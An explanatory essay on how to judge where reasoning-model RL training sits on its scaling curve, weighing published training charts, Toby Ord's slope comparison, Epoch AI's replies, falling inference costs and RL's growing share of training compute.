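# Are returns to reasoning-model training still large? How to judge where a training method sits on its scaling curve

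## What does it mean to say that reasoning-model training is early on its scaling curve?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing, often at length, before it answers. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI released the first prominent example, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. To see how far a training method can go, researchers plot a scaling curve, which shows a model's performance against the computing power used to train it.

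Later that January, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that with this kind of training "we are still very early on the scaling curve". He said that every developer was spending little on it, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough to get "huge gains". Companies were hurrying to raise their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then to billions.

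Amodei wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip sales to China, and used the remark about the curve to explain how DeepSeek could roughly match o1 for little money without having overtaken the American laboratories. Amodei argued that several companies can build good reasoning models at the cheap end of a new curve, as long as each starts from a strong pre-trained model, but that this stops being true as everyone moves further up. Amodei limited the claim to certain tasks with objectively measurable results, such as mathematics and coding competitions, and to reasoning that resembles those tasks. The race did happen. A year later, Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, described the laboratories as "laser focused" on scaling compute for RL.

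### Pre-training and RL training

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces the base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pre-training. Developers track pre-training using the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts.

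RL training comes after pre-training, so pre-training loss does not reflect it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, makes this point in arguing that loss alone is a poor basis for safety limits. For example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gaps between the scores are approximate because the test configurations differed.

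DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the fullest early account of the RL stage, and one example is enough to show how the method works. The last step of a contest problem that the paper prints in full is to find the positive integer *n* for which *n*⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The answer is 12, because 12⁴ + 289 = 21,025 = 145².

The model writes 16 separate rollouts, that is, 16 complete attempts. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Suppose that four of them finish with 12 in the place where the instructions ask for the final answer, and that the other twelve finish with a wrong number or run out of room. A short program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is a verifiable reward. The program ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns as much as a proof. (DeepSeek added a second reward,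 with the same weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the prescribed tags. The example leaves it out.)

Next, the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With four successes in 16, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then updates the model's parameters to make the text of the four correct rollouts more probable and the text of the other twelve less probable, with a limit on how far a single update can go. If all 16 attempts had succeeded, or all 16 had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the problem, so this kind of RL training needs problems that the model solves some of the time.

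DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 problems in each step, generating about 5.3 million rollouts in total. The model's pass@1 (the share of problems it solves in one attempt) on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero went straight from base model to RL training, while the released R1 had further stages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites an estimate by Ege Erdil that the RL phase of R1 cost only about $1 million, at a time when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training one model. If Erdil is right, the RL phase of the model that brought reasoning models to wide public attention cost about as much as the larger sum in Amodei's example.

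### Longer answers

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both answer length and score jumped. The model had gained, in part, an ability to make good use of longer answers.

Inference scaling means spending more compute on each answer when a model is in use. It worked badly before RL training. Epoch AI notes, for example, that the original GPT-4 got sharply diminishing returns when prompted to think for longer. Inference scaling is now an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family of July 2026 came in three sizes, each with five or six settings for reasoning effort (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve with extra thinking only up to the most compute they used on a task in training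 from models that keep improving beyond it.

So a reasoning model's score depends on both the compute used once to train it and the compute used to answer each question. Amodei's claim is about training. If a newer model also produces reasoning ten times as long, comparing its score with an older model's mixes the effects of both kinds of compute, and many loose claims about the returns to RL come from comparisons like that.

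### Compute and logarithmic axes

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The pseudonymous poster backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that this total includes RL training. A processor performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and ten thousand of these processors would need nearly four months.

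Quantities that range this widely do not fit on an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from $0.1 million to $1 million takes up the same space as the step from $1 billion to $10 billion. Scaling curves nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, including those in OpenAI's charts for o1. If the score follows a rising straight line on such a chart, it increases by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute. That number is the slope. People in the field call this relationship log-linear, although the technical name for the chart is linear-log.

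Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis can easily make progress look better than it is. A straight line on such a chart means that compute has to grow exponentially for progress to continue at a steady rate. The familiar chart of Moore's law has a logarithmic vertical axis instead, so a straight line there represents exponential growth and makes the gain look smaller than it is. Forethought was writing about inference scaling, but the same applies to charts of training.

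### Three meanings of "steep"

On a log-linear curve, each tenfold increase in spending on RL training adds the same number of points to a test score, say 15. Going from $0.1 million to $1 million then costs an extra $0.9 million, while going from $1 billion to $10 billion costs an extra $9 billion for the same gain.

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points anywhere on this curve, but the gain per dollar is ten thousand times larger at the bottom than at the top. The first step yields nearly 17 points for each extra million dollars, and the last yields less than 0.002. Two companies can therefore truthfully report very different returns if one has just taken the first step and the other the last, even though the relation between compute and score is the same for both.

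People also use "steep" to describe the gain per year, which depends on how quickly a company increases its budget. On the imaginary curve, a company gains 15 points a year if it multiplies its budget by ten every year, and 4.5 points if it doubles it, because a doubling is about three tenths of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

Better methods and cheaper hardware add to the yearly figure. Amodei calls this shifting the curve. If an improvement doubles efficiency, a model that used to cost $10 million to train costs $5 million. He guessed that such improvements cut costs about fourfold each year, which on the imaginary curve would add 9 points a year with no rise in spending. His guess was for AI training in general, and he gave no separate figure for RL.

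A new training method can have a very high gain per year for a time. While RL training takes up a small part of the frontier training budget (the compute used in the largest training runs of the day), a company can multiply it by ten in a few months by moving chips over from other work. Suppose spending on RL training goes from $1 million to $1 billion in two years. At 15 points per tenfold increase, those three tenfold increases add 45 points, or more than 22 points a year. By then RL training may account for much of the budget, and it can grow only as fast as the budget does. If the budget triples each year, the gain falls to about 7 points a year, a third of the earlier rate. Observers might well conclude that the method had reached its limit, even though each tenfold increase would still add 15 points.

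It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and take fast progress per year as evidence of a good slope. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Fast-growing budgets or longer answers could produce that yearly gain even if RL training's slope is not unusually good.

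### Curves that flatten

Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% can't keep rising in a straight line forever. In Amodei's illustration of scaling in general, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. At that rate, two more tenfold increases in spending would bring the score to 100%, but real curves flatten before they reach the maximum.

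The curve is usually a sigmoid, which looks like a stretched letter S. With compute on a logarithmic axis, results are almost flat at first, then climb, then level off towards a ceiling that they never quite reach. The climb in the middle is close to a straight line. In the inference-scaling charts that Forethought examined, results looked fairly linear between about 20% and 80%, although the whole curve was an S.

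The test may set the ceiling on scores, in which case a harder test will show that the model is still improving. The training recipe can also have its own ceiling, well below 100%, that no amount of compute will overcome. Changing the recipe can raise that ceiling. Forethought gives the example of replacing an approach that levels off at 40% with one that levels off at 80%, and rates this well above a change that only reduces the compute needed for the same scores by a constant factor.

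The table puts the log-linear curve beside an invented sigmoid with a ceiling of 60%.

| Spending on RL training | Extra cost | Score if log-linear | Score if sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million to $1 million | $0.9 million | 10 to 25 | 3 to 10 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $9 million | 25 to 40 | 10 to 27 |
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | 40 to 55 | 27 to 46 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | 55 to 70 | 46 to 56 |
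| $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion | 70 to 85 | 56 to 59 |

The log-linear curve has a constant slope, so "early" can only mean that the next tenfold increase is cheap. On the sigmoid, "early" also describes the slope. A developer who has spent $100 million has seen gains of 17 and then 19 points, and by extending the line would forecast scores of 65 at $1 billion and 84 at $10 billion. The true scores are 56 and 59. The first step adds only 7 points, so a method at the start of its range can look worse than it is.

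Amodei called RL training early because everyone was spending so little on it, which is a claim about the price of the next step. His phrase "huge gains" also describes the slope, but only at the low end, between $0.1 million and $1 million. By February 2026 he was making a broader claim. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel observed that RL had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that performance rose log-linearly with training time on a wide variety of RL tasks, and that Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training".

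Progress can become very expensive even when the slope is constant. If a company once spent $1 million and now spends $1 billion, the next tenfold increase costs a thousand times what it did then. Judging whether the returns are still large requires knowing both how much the next tenfold increase costs and whether it still adds as many points as before.

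## What do the published training curves show?

The RL charts that OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta released with their models all show scores rising steadily with more training. The slope is much harder to read, and most of the public argument about it rests on a few data points from one mathematics competition. To show how much compute or money the next tenfold increase in training would take and how many points it would add, a chart would have to plot scores against RL training compute, in FLOP or dollars, and hold the length of the model's reasoning fixed during the test. Each of these charts lacks at least one of those features.

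### OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, has two scatter plots of o1's pass@1 on AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis. In the left plot, this is the compute OpenAI used for RL training, and in the right plot, it is the compute the model used to answer. The points rise in a fairly straight line in both.

OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes. Readers could see that more RL training helped, but not how much more OpenAI had used or how the total compared with pre-training. In November 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used another version of the chart with relative numbers, which show that each plot spans about a hundredfold increase. Relative numbers are enough to calculate a slope but not the price, because a hundredfold increase could run from $10,000 to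 $1 million or from $1 million to $100 million.

OpenAI's caption also omits how long o1 reasoned at each point in its training. If its answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, the left-hand plot combines gains from better reasoning with gains from longer reasoning. Inference compute alone can raise AIME scores substantially. The finished o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring function picked from 1,000.

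o3 followed in April 2025. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had used ten times as much training compute and ten times as much reasoning per answer, and was still seeing clear gains. It compared the trend to the one it had seen in pre-training its GPT models. A chart in the launch video plots AIME accuracy against RL compute. Ord reads it as showing three tenfold increases in compute during o1's training and a fourth during o3's, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88%.

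That is an average of 15.5 points per tenfold increase, against 16.5 in the older chart. The two charts agree quite well even though they use different versions of AIME, and both are close to the 15 points of the imaginary curve in the previous section. The final stretch is harder to interpret because it involves a different model and more changed than the amount of compute. OpenAI also used RL to teach o3 to work with tools such as web search and a Python interpreter.

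### Training steps in place of compute

*DeepSeek-R1* plots R1-Zero's AIME accuracy and average answer length against training steps in separate charts, where a step is one update of the model. DeepSeek disclosed far more about its procedure than OpenAI did, including the number of rollouts per step. But the compute per step varies with the length of the rollouts, and a model writing 8,000 tokens per rollout uses about ten times as much compute as one writing 800.

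Plotting scores against training steps instead of compute can make returns look much larger. Suppose that average response length grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, which is a simplification of what happened to R1-Zero. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps. The second half of the run uses three times as much compute as the first half, and ten times as many steps take a hundred times as much compute. A score that rises by 30 points for every tenfold increase in steps therefore rises by only 15 for every tenfold increase in compute, so the slope is twice as steep on a chart drawn against steps.

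Meta also measured training in steps. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented the first model from Meta's Superintelligence Labs, with two RL charts that are the most detailed a large developer released with a model in the first half of that year. One chart shows log-linear growth on the training problems in both pass@1 and pass@16, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Meta takes the rise in both as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of approaches it tries.

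The other chart shows accuracy on held-out tasks, which were not used in training. This chart matters more, because a model can improve on its training problems just by learning those problems. Accuracy on the held-out tasks also rises smoothly, but Meta uses the word "log-linear" only for the training data. The announcement is therefore stronger evidence that the gains carry over to new tasks than that they do so at a constant slope.

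For pre-training, the same announcement compares recipes in FLOP. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that its new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, to reach the same capabilities. It gave no such comparison for RL, and an outsider would struggle to make one, because the compute per step would have risen and fallen with the length of the model's reasoning. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer. A penalty for long thinking in Meta's reward then led it to cut its reasoning sharply while still solving the problems, after which it began to reason at greater length again.

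### Releases in late 2026

*Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, September 2026) charts the effect of adding RL to a model that has already had a lot of it. SWE-2 is a coding model from Cognition, the company behind the software agent Devin. Cognition built it by doing more RL on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose developer had already put it through extensive RL for coding.

The further training raised Kimi K3's scores by 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, one of Cognition's own coding tests, its score rose from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, it rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Kimi K3 clearly still had room to improve through RL, but after the extra training it was still far behind the best models on the harder test.

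Cognition's chart plots the best score available at each cost of using the model, and the whole line shifts between Kimi K3 and the end of training. The reward that produced this shift is *R* = *S* − *λC*, where *S* is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, *C* is the cost of the rollout, and *λ* sets the weight on cost. Cognition gives each reasoning-effort setting its own *λ* and trains all the settings in a single run. Because a success earns a higher reward when it costs less, training favors rollouts that stop exploring once they have enough information.

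The horizontal axis shows the cost of answers, not of training, so none of this gives a slope for training. If Cognition had only doubled the RL compute already in Kimi K3, the 6-point gain would correspond to about 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, a steeper slope than o1's. If it had raised the total a hundredfold, the slope would be 3 points per tenfold increase.

Final scores are no easier to interpret, because they reflect pre-training as well as RL. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 2026), Thinking Machines Lab credits the model's gains to improvements at every stage of training, including more efficient pre-training and "a large, unified RL run". Base models also began to improve much faster during 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures OpenAI released for 13 base models since GPT-3.5.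 The models' log-perplexity, a measure of pre-training loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

OpenAI's figures are a curve for pre-training, plotted against release date, and don't directly measure the effect of RL. But they make it risky to credit RL with the whole difference between a reasoning model from 2025 and one from late 2026.

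### Amodei's unpublished curves

Nearly all the public evidence on slope comes from AIME. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel in an interview that Anthropic sees log-linear gains on many kinds of RL task, which would add a great deal to that evidence if outsiders could check it. He cited other companies' published results on mathematics contests, but Anthropic has not published its own data. He named no tasks, gave no slopes, and described the horizontal axis only as "how long we've trained it", which could mean steps, hours or compute.

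It is also unclear what "the same scaling" means for RL and pre-training, because pre-training laws relate compute to loss, while the RL charts relate it to test scores. The phrase most naturally means that both improve in a regular way over many tenfold increases in compute. That does not show that a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth as much as one in pre-training compute. Amodei is one of the few people who can see such curves, but he also runs a company that sells the resulting models.

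Amodei expects RL to keep producing gains more because of the variety of training tasks than because of the slope on any one of them. He recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of literary text, generalised poorly, and that broad generalisation began with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide range of web text. He says RL is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other kinds of work. If he is right, a curve for AIME alone understates the benefits of RL training, because much of the gain from later training would appear on other tasks.

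### Ord's comparison of slopes

Ord drew a much less favourable conclusion from the o1 charts by comparing the two plots, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

In the right-hand plot, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises o1's AIME score from about 20% to about 80%. Ord finds the same rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of AIME, and for many OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. In the left-hand plot, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raises o1's score from about 33% to about 66%. That gain is a little over half as large, so he treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times as much inference compute but 10,000 times as much RL compute.

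The table works out the same rise from each chart separately.

| Curve | Change in AIME score | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase | Compute needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, RL training | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 | about 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, RL training | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 | about 7,400 times |

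A difference of a point or two in the slope changes the required increase in RL compute by thousands, because the slope determines an exponent. If the slope were actually 20 points per tenfold increase, a thousandfold increase in RL compute would be enough. The figure of 10,000 is therefore best read as "somewhere in the thousands". Even so, RL training had a clearly shallower slope than inference on these charts, so this part of Ord's argument is well supported for OpenAI's models of 2024 and early 2025.

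Ord checked the rule against later models. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference to produce the same gain, then ten times as much RL should raise scores as much as using about three times as many tokens (the square root of 10 is 3.16). OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and its charts show o3 matching o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. This tests the rule because Ord had separate figures for the increase in RL and the saving in tokens.

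The second check is weaker. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 to match its scores on GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software problems). This would fit Ord's rule if OpenAI had again multiplied RL compute by ten, but Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and assumes the tenfold increase because it would fit. A better base model or better training tasks could have produced the same reduction in tokens.

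Ord also suggests that the slope is poor because RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information to learn from per FLOP as next-token prediction does. This helps explain why RL needs so much compute, but a fixed disadvantage would only shift the curve to the right without changing its slope. The disadvantage would flatten the curve only if it grew during training. That can happen when answers get longer, because a rollout graded only on its final answer receives one reward whether it runs to 500 tokens or 50,000. Part of the poor slope might therefore be avoidable. Length penalties like those Meta and Cognition use should slow the growth in compute per rollout, although neither company has shown that they steepen the curve.

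### How much comes from longer reasoning

RL training improves a model's answers at a given length and teaches the model to use much longer reasoning. To separate the two effects, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, the earlier model it was probably built from. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths and drew a line through them. Sonnet 3.6, which gives much shorter answers, falls only slightly below that line.

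The small gap between Sonnet 3.6 and the line is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the gain comes from reasoning about 30 times as long, which moves the model along the line. Sonnet 3.7 gains about 60 points on an AIME benchmark for each hundredfold increase in tokens, so at that rate a thirtyfold increase would add about 44 points. The developer pays for the RL training once, but someone pays for the extra tokens every time the model answers at that level.

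RL still mattered, because the extra tokens are much less useful without it. The original GPT-4, for example, gained little from thinking longer. The comparison also depends on Sonnet 3.6 being the starting point for Sonnet 3.7. If Anthropic improved the underlying model in between, the share due to RL at equal length would be even smaller.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a February 2026 reply to Ord, accepts most of this. It agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs, and that adding inference often looks more efficient than adding RL when a model can already solve a task with more inference. These two points are the best-supported part of Ord's argument.

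The reply also points to tasks that an earlier model could not complete with any amount of inference. Many of the long software tasks that the research organisation METR uses to test models are of this kind. Ord's rule gives no exchange rate between RL and inference for these tasks, because it compares two ways of reaching the same score and here only RL reaches it. A curve for AIME is poorly suited to showing this sort of gain, because o1 could reach 20% on it with very little thinking.

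### The millionfold estimate

Ord also estimated how much RL compute it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates, one of them from Andy Jones's experiments with board games, suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute, which is three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does for the same gain, it needs six, or a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord uses this figure to argue that scaling RL took little compute only because it began from such a small base.

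He calls this an educated guess, and it depends on three assumptions all being true. The exchange rate between training and inference must apply to reasoning models, although both estimates of it predate o1. The RL slope must stay at half the inference slope over six tenfold increases, although the longest public curve covers four. And performance on AIME must be a good proxy for the broad improvement people associate with a new GPT generation.

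The estimate is very sensitive to these assumptions. If RL needed one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, the millionfold increase would shrink to about 32,000, and if the two slopes were equal, it would shrink to 1,000. Whether a company could afford the next step depends heavily on which figure is right, and the evidence doesn't show which one is. The estimate gives a reason to doubt that RL and pre-training have equal slopes, but it is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

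The estimate also implies that RL had already produced a considerable gain. Ord thinks developers had raised RL compute roughly a millionfold by November 2025, which by his figures had given them about one GPT-sized jump.

### Could the slope have improved?

Epoch AI objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see. The complaint about the axis is only partly fair, because Ord also used the version with relative numbers. The complaint about the number of points is harder to answer, because everything he measured directly from training curves comes from one company and one competition.

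The more important objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Epoch AI points to an academic study of RL scaling in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, on comparable benchmarks. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the whole difference Ord found between RL and inference, although the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3 and so cannot establish OpenAI's current slope. Doubling the RL slope in Ord's calculation would cut the 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold.

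Epoch AI thinks an improvement of this kind is likely. RL was a small part of total training cost when OpenAI built o1 and o3, so the company had little reason to economise on it. Since then, developers have had strong reasons to find better algorithms, and they have built better and more varied training tasks. Much of the effort has gone into extending RL beyond mathematics and code, which an AIME curve would not show.

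All this is plausible, but it is an argument about what developers probably did. No public curve from a leading 2026 model lets anyone measure the new slope the way Ord measured the old one. SWE-2 shows that a strong reasoning model could still gain from more RL, and Muse Spark shows smooth progress on new tasks. Both results are consistent with a steeper slope than o1's, but also with the same slope and a much larger budget.

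### The falling price of a fixed capability

Ord worried that RL imposes an inference cost on developers with every use. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

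The price falls as hardware gets cheaper and developers find ways to generate each token with less computation. Developers can also train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. More RL training also lowers the price. With ten times as much RL, o3 matched o1 using a third of the tokens. Ord counted this as a modest return, but it was a large cut in cost for anyone content with o1's performance.

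Epoch AI's later work estimated a faster decline. In September, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. The estimate comes from a longer study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and finds an average price fall of about 47% a quarter since 2023.

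How quickly costs fall depends a good deal on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. If so, some of the early decline comes from falling profit margins rather than from lower costs of running the model.

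Still, prices are falling fast enough that the added cost of longer reasoning does not last long for any particular capability, though Ord was right that it applies to every use. Suppose a new reasoning model needs 30 times the usual amount of inference to reach a certain score. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the price of that score will return to the old level in about 16 months. If they fall fivefold a year, it will take just over two years.

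High running costs return with each new model that reasons for longer than the last. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, at first for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold each year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. By then, developers will be selling a newer model that costs far more to run.

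## How much of the cheap scale-up has been used?

Scaling up RL adds little to the total compute for training a model as long as RL is a small part of that total. Let *r* be the compute for RL divided by the compute for pre-training. If pre-training uses 1 unit of compute, the two stages together use 1 + *r*. Ten times as much RL on the same base model brings the total to 1 + 10*r*, an increase by a factor of (1 + 10*r*)/(1 + *r*).

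The table applies this formula to a base model that cost $100 million to pre-train.

| *r* before the step | Spending on RL | Total training cost | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1 million to $10 million | $101 million to $110 million | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | $10 million to $100 million | $110 million to $200 million | 1.8 |
| 1 | $100 million to $1 billion | $200 million to $1.1 billion | 5.5 |
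| 10 | $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.1 billion to $10.1 billion | 9.2 |

On a log-linear curve, the tenfold increase in RL training in each row adds the same number of points to the model's score. Over the first two rows, RL training grows a hundredfold, but the total doesn't quite double. Over the next two, RL training grows another hundredfold and the total grows about 50-fold.

A small *r* also lets RL grow much faster than the company's budget. At *r* = 0.01, a company with a fixed budget can increase RL tenfold by cutting pre-training by 9%. At *r* = 1, it can at most double RL, and only by giving up pre-training altogether.

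The formula applies only if the company running the RL also pays for pre-training. A company that starts from someone else's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, pays only for the RL, so its bill rises tenfold with each tenfold step, however small *r* is.

### Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025

In May 2025 Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to estimate how far RL compute was from the frontier training budget. He interpreted OpenAI's tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3, released four months apart, as an increase in RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if the chart's compute figures included pre-training.

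OpenAI published no absolute numbers, so he turned to models whose developers had disclosed more. For DeepSeek's R1, he used Erdil's estimate that RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the pre-training compute. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. That is about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train the underlying Llama model.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less compute for RL. Its RL stage had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per rollout, that makes about 460 million tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the total for this 14-billion-parameter model is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, under 0.01% of its pre-training compute.

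Both models did well on benchmarks, but before the RL stage, Nvidia had trained its model on reasoning generated by R1, and Microsoft had used reasoning generated by o3-mini. DeepSeek and OpenAI had in effect already done part of the RL, so these low figures are a poor guide to the resources needed to advance the frontier.

The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 170 times Erdil's figure for R1. Josh You calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would probably reach the total compute of frontier training runs by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as that total, about fourfold a year.

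That would be a sharp slowdown in compute growth, from about 1,000x a year to about 4x. Josh You thought that progress in reasoning models might slow as well. But he acknowledged that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case slower compute growth would matter less.

### DeepSeek's two figures

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives a much lower figure for DeepSeek. It puts the RL training of R1-Zero at 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75% of pre-training.

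Epoch AI's 20% compares FLOP and refers to R1, while the 3.75% compares chip time and refers to R1-Zero. But converting chip time to FLOP widens the gap, because chips usually do fewer operations per hour in RL than in pre-training. They spend much of the time in RL generating rollouts one token at a time. An H800 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If DeepSeek's chips averaged 5% to 20% of that speed, 100,000 hours would amount to between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1% to 2% of pre-training. Even at full speed, the total would be 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well below Erdil's 6 × 10²³.

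DeepSeek's count of its rollouts also suggests that Erdil's estimate is too high. The estimate assumes that the RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens. Even if all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's rollouts had run to the maximum length, they would have totaled only about 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's figure. The released R1 went through more RL, but this additional RL would have had to be about ten times as large as R1-Zero's entire run to make up the difference, which is unlikely.

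The 20% figure is therefore probably much too high. At $2 per chip-hour, the cloud price Epoch AI uses, R1-Zero's RL cost about $200,000, which is closer to the smaller sum in Amodei's example than to the larger. Ten times as much RL would have multiplied DeepSeek's total by 2.5 at *r* = 0.2, but by less than 1.2 at *r* = 0.02.

It also pushes back the forecast. If the best reasoning models of early 2025 started at a tenth of the level Josh You assumed, RL would need between three and a half and seven more months to catch up with a frontier growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's models may have started higher than DeepSeek's, though.

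### From a few percent to more than half

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart of the pre-training and RL compute behind each generation of Grok. Ord reads the two as roughly equal for Grok 4. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the one from o1 to o3, which was at least tenfold. If RL compute rose tenfold and pre-training compute stayed the same, RL went from about a tenth of pre-training compute to roughly the same amount in one generation, while total training compute rose by a factor of only about 1.8.

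Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If half of that went to RL, as a bar in a launch video suggests, xAI spent about $250 million on RL, six months after Amodei wrote that companies were hurrying to reach hundreds of millions. The bar is weak evidence for an exact ratio, but it does suggest that RL was no longer a negligible part of xAI's training costs.

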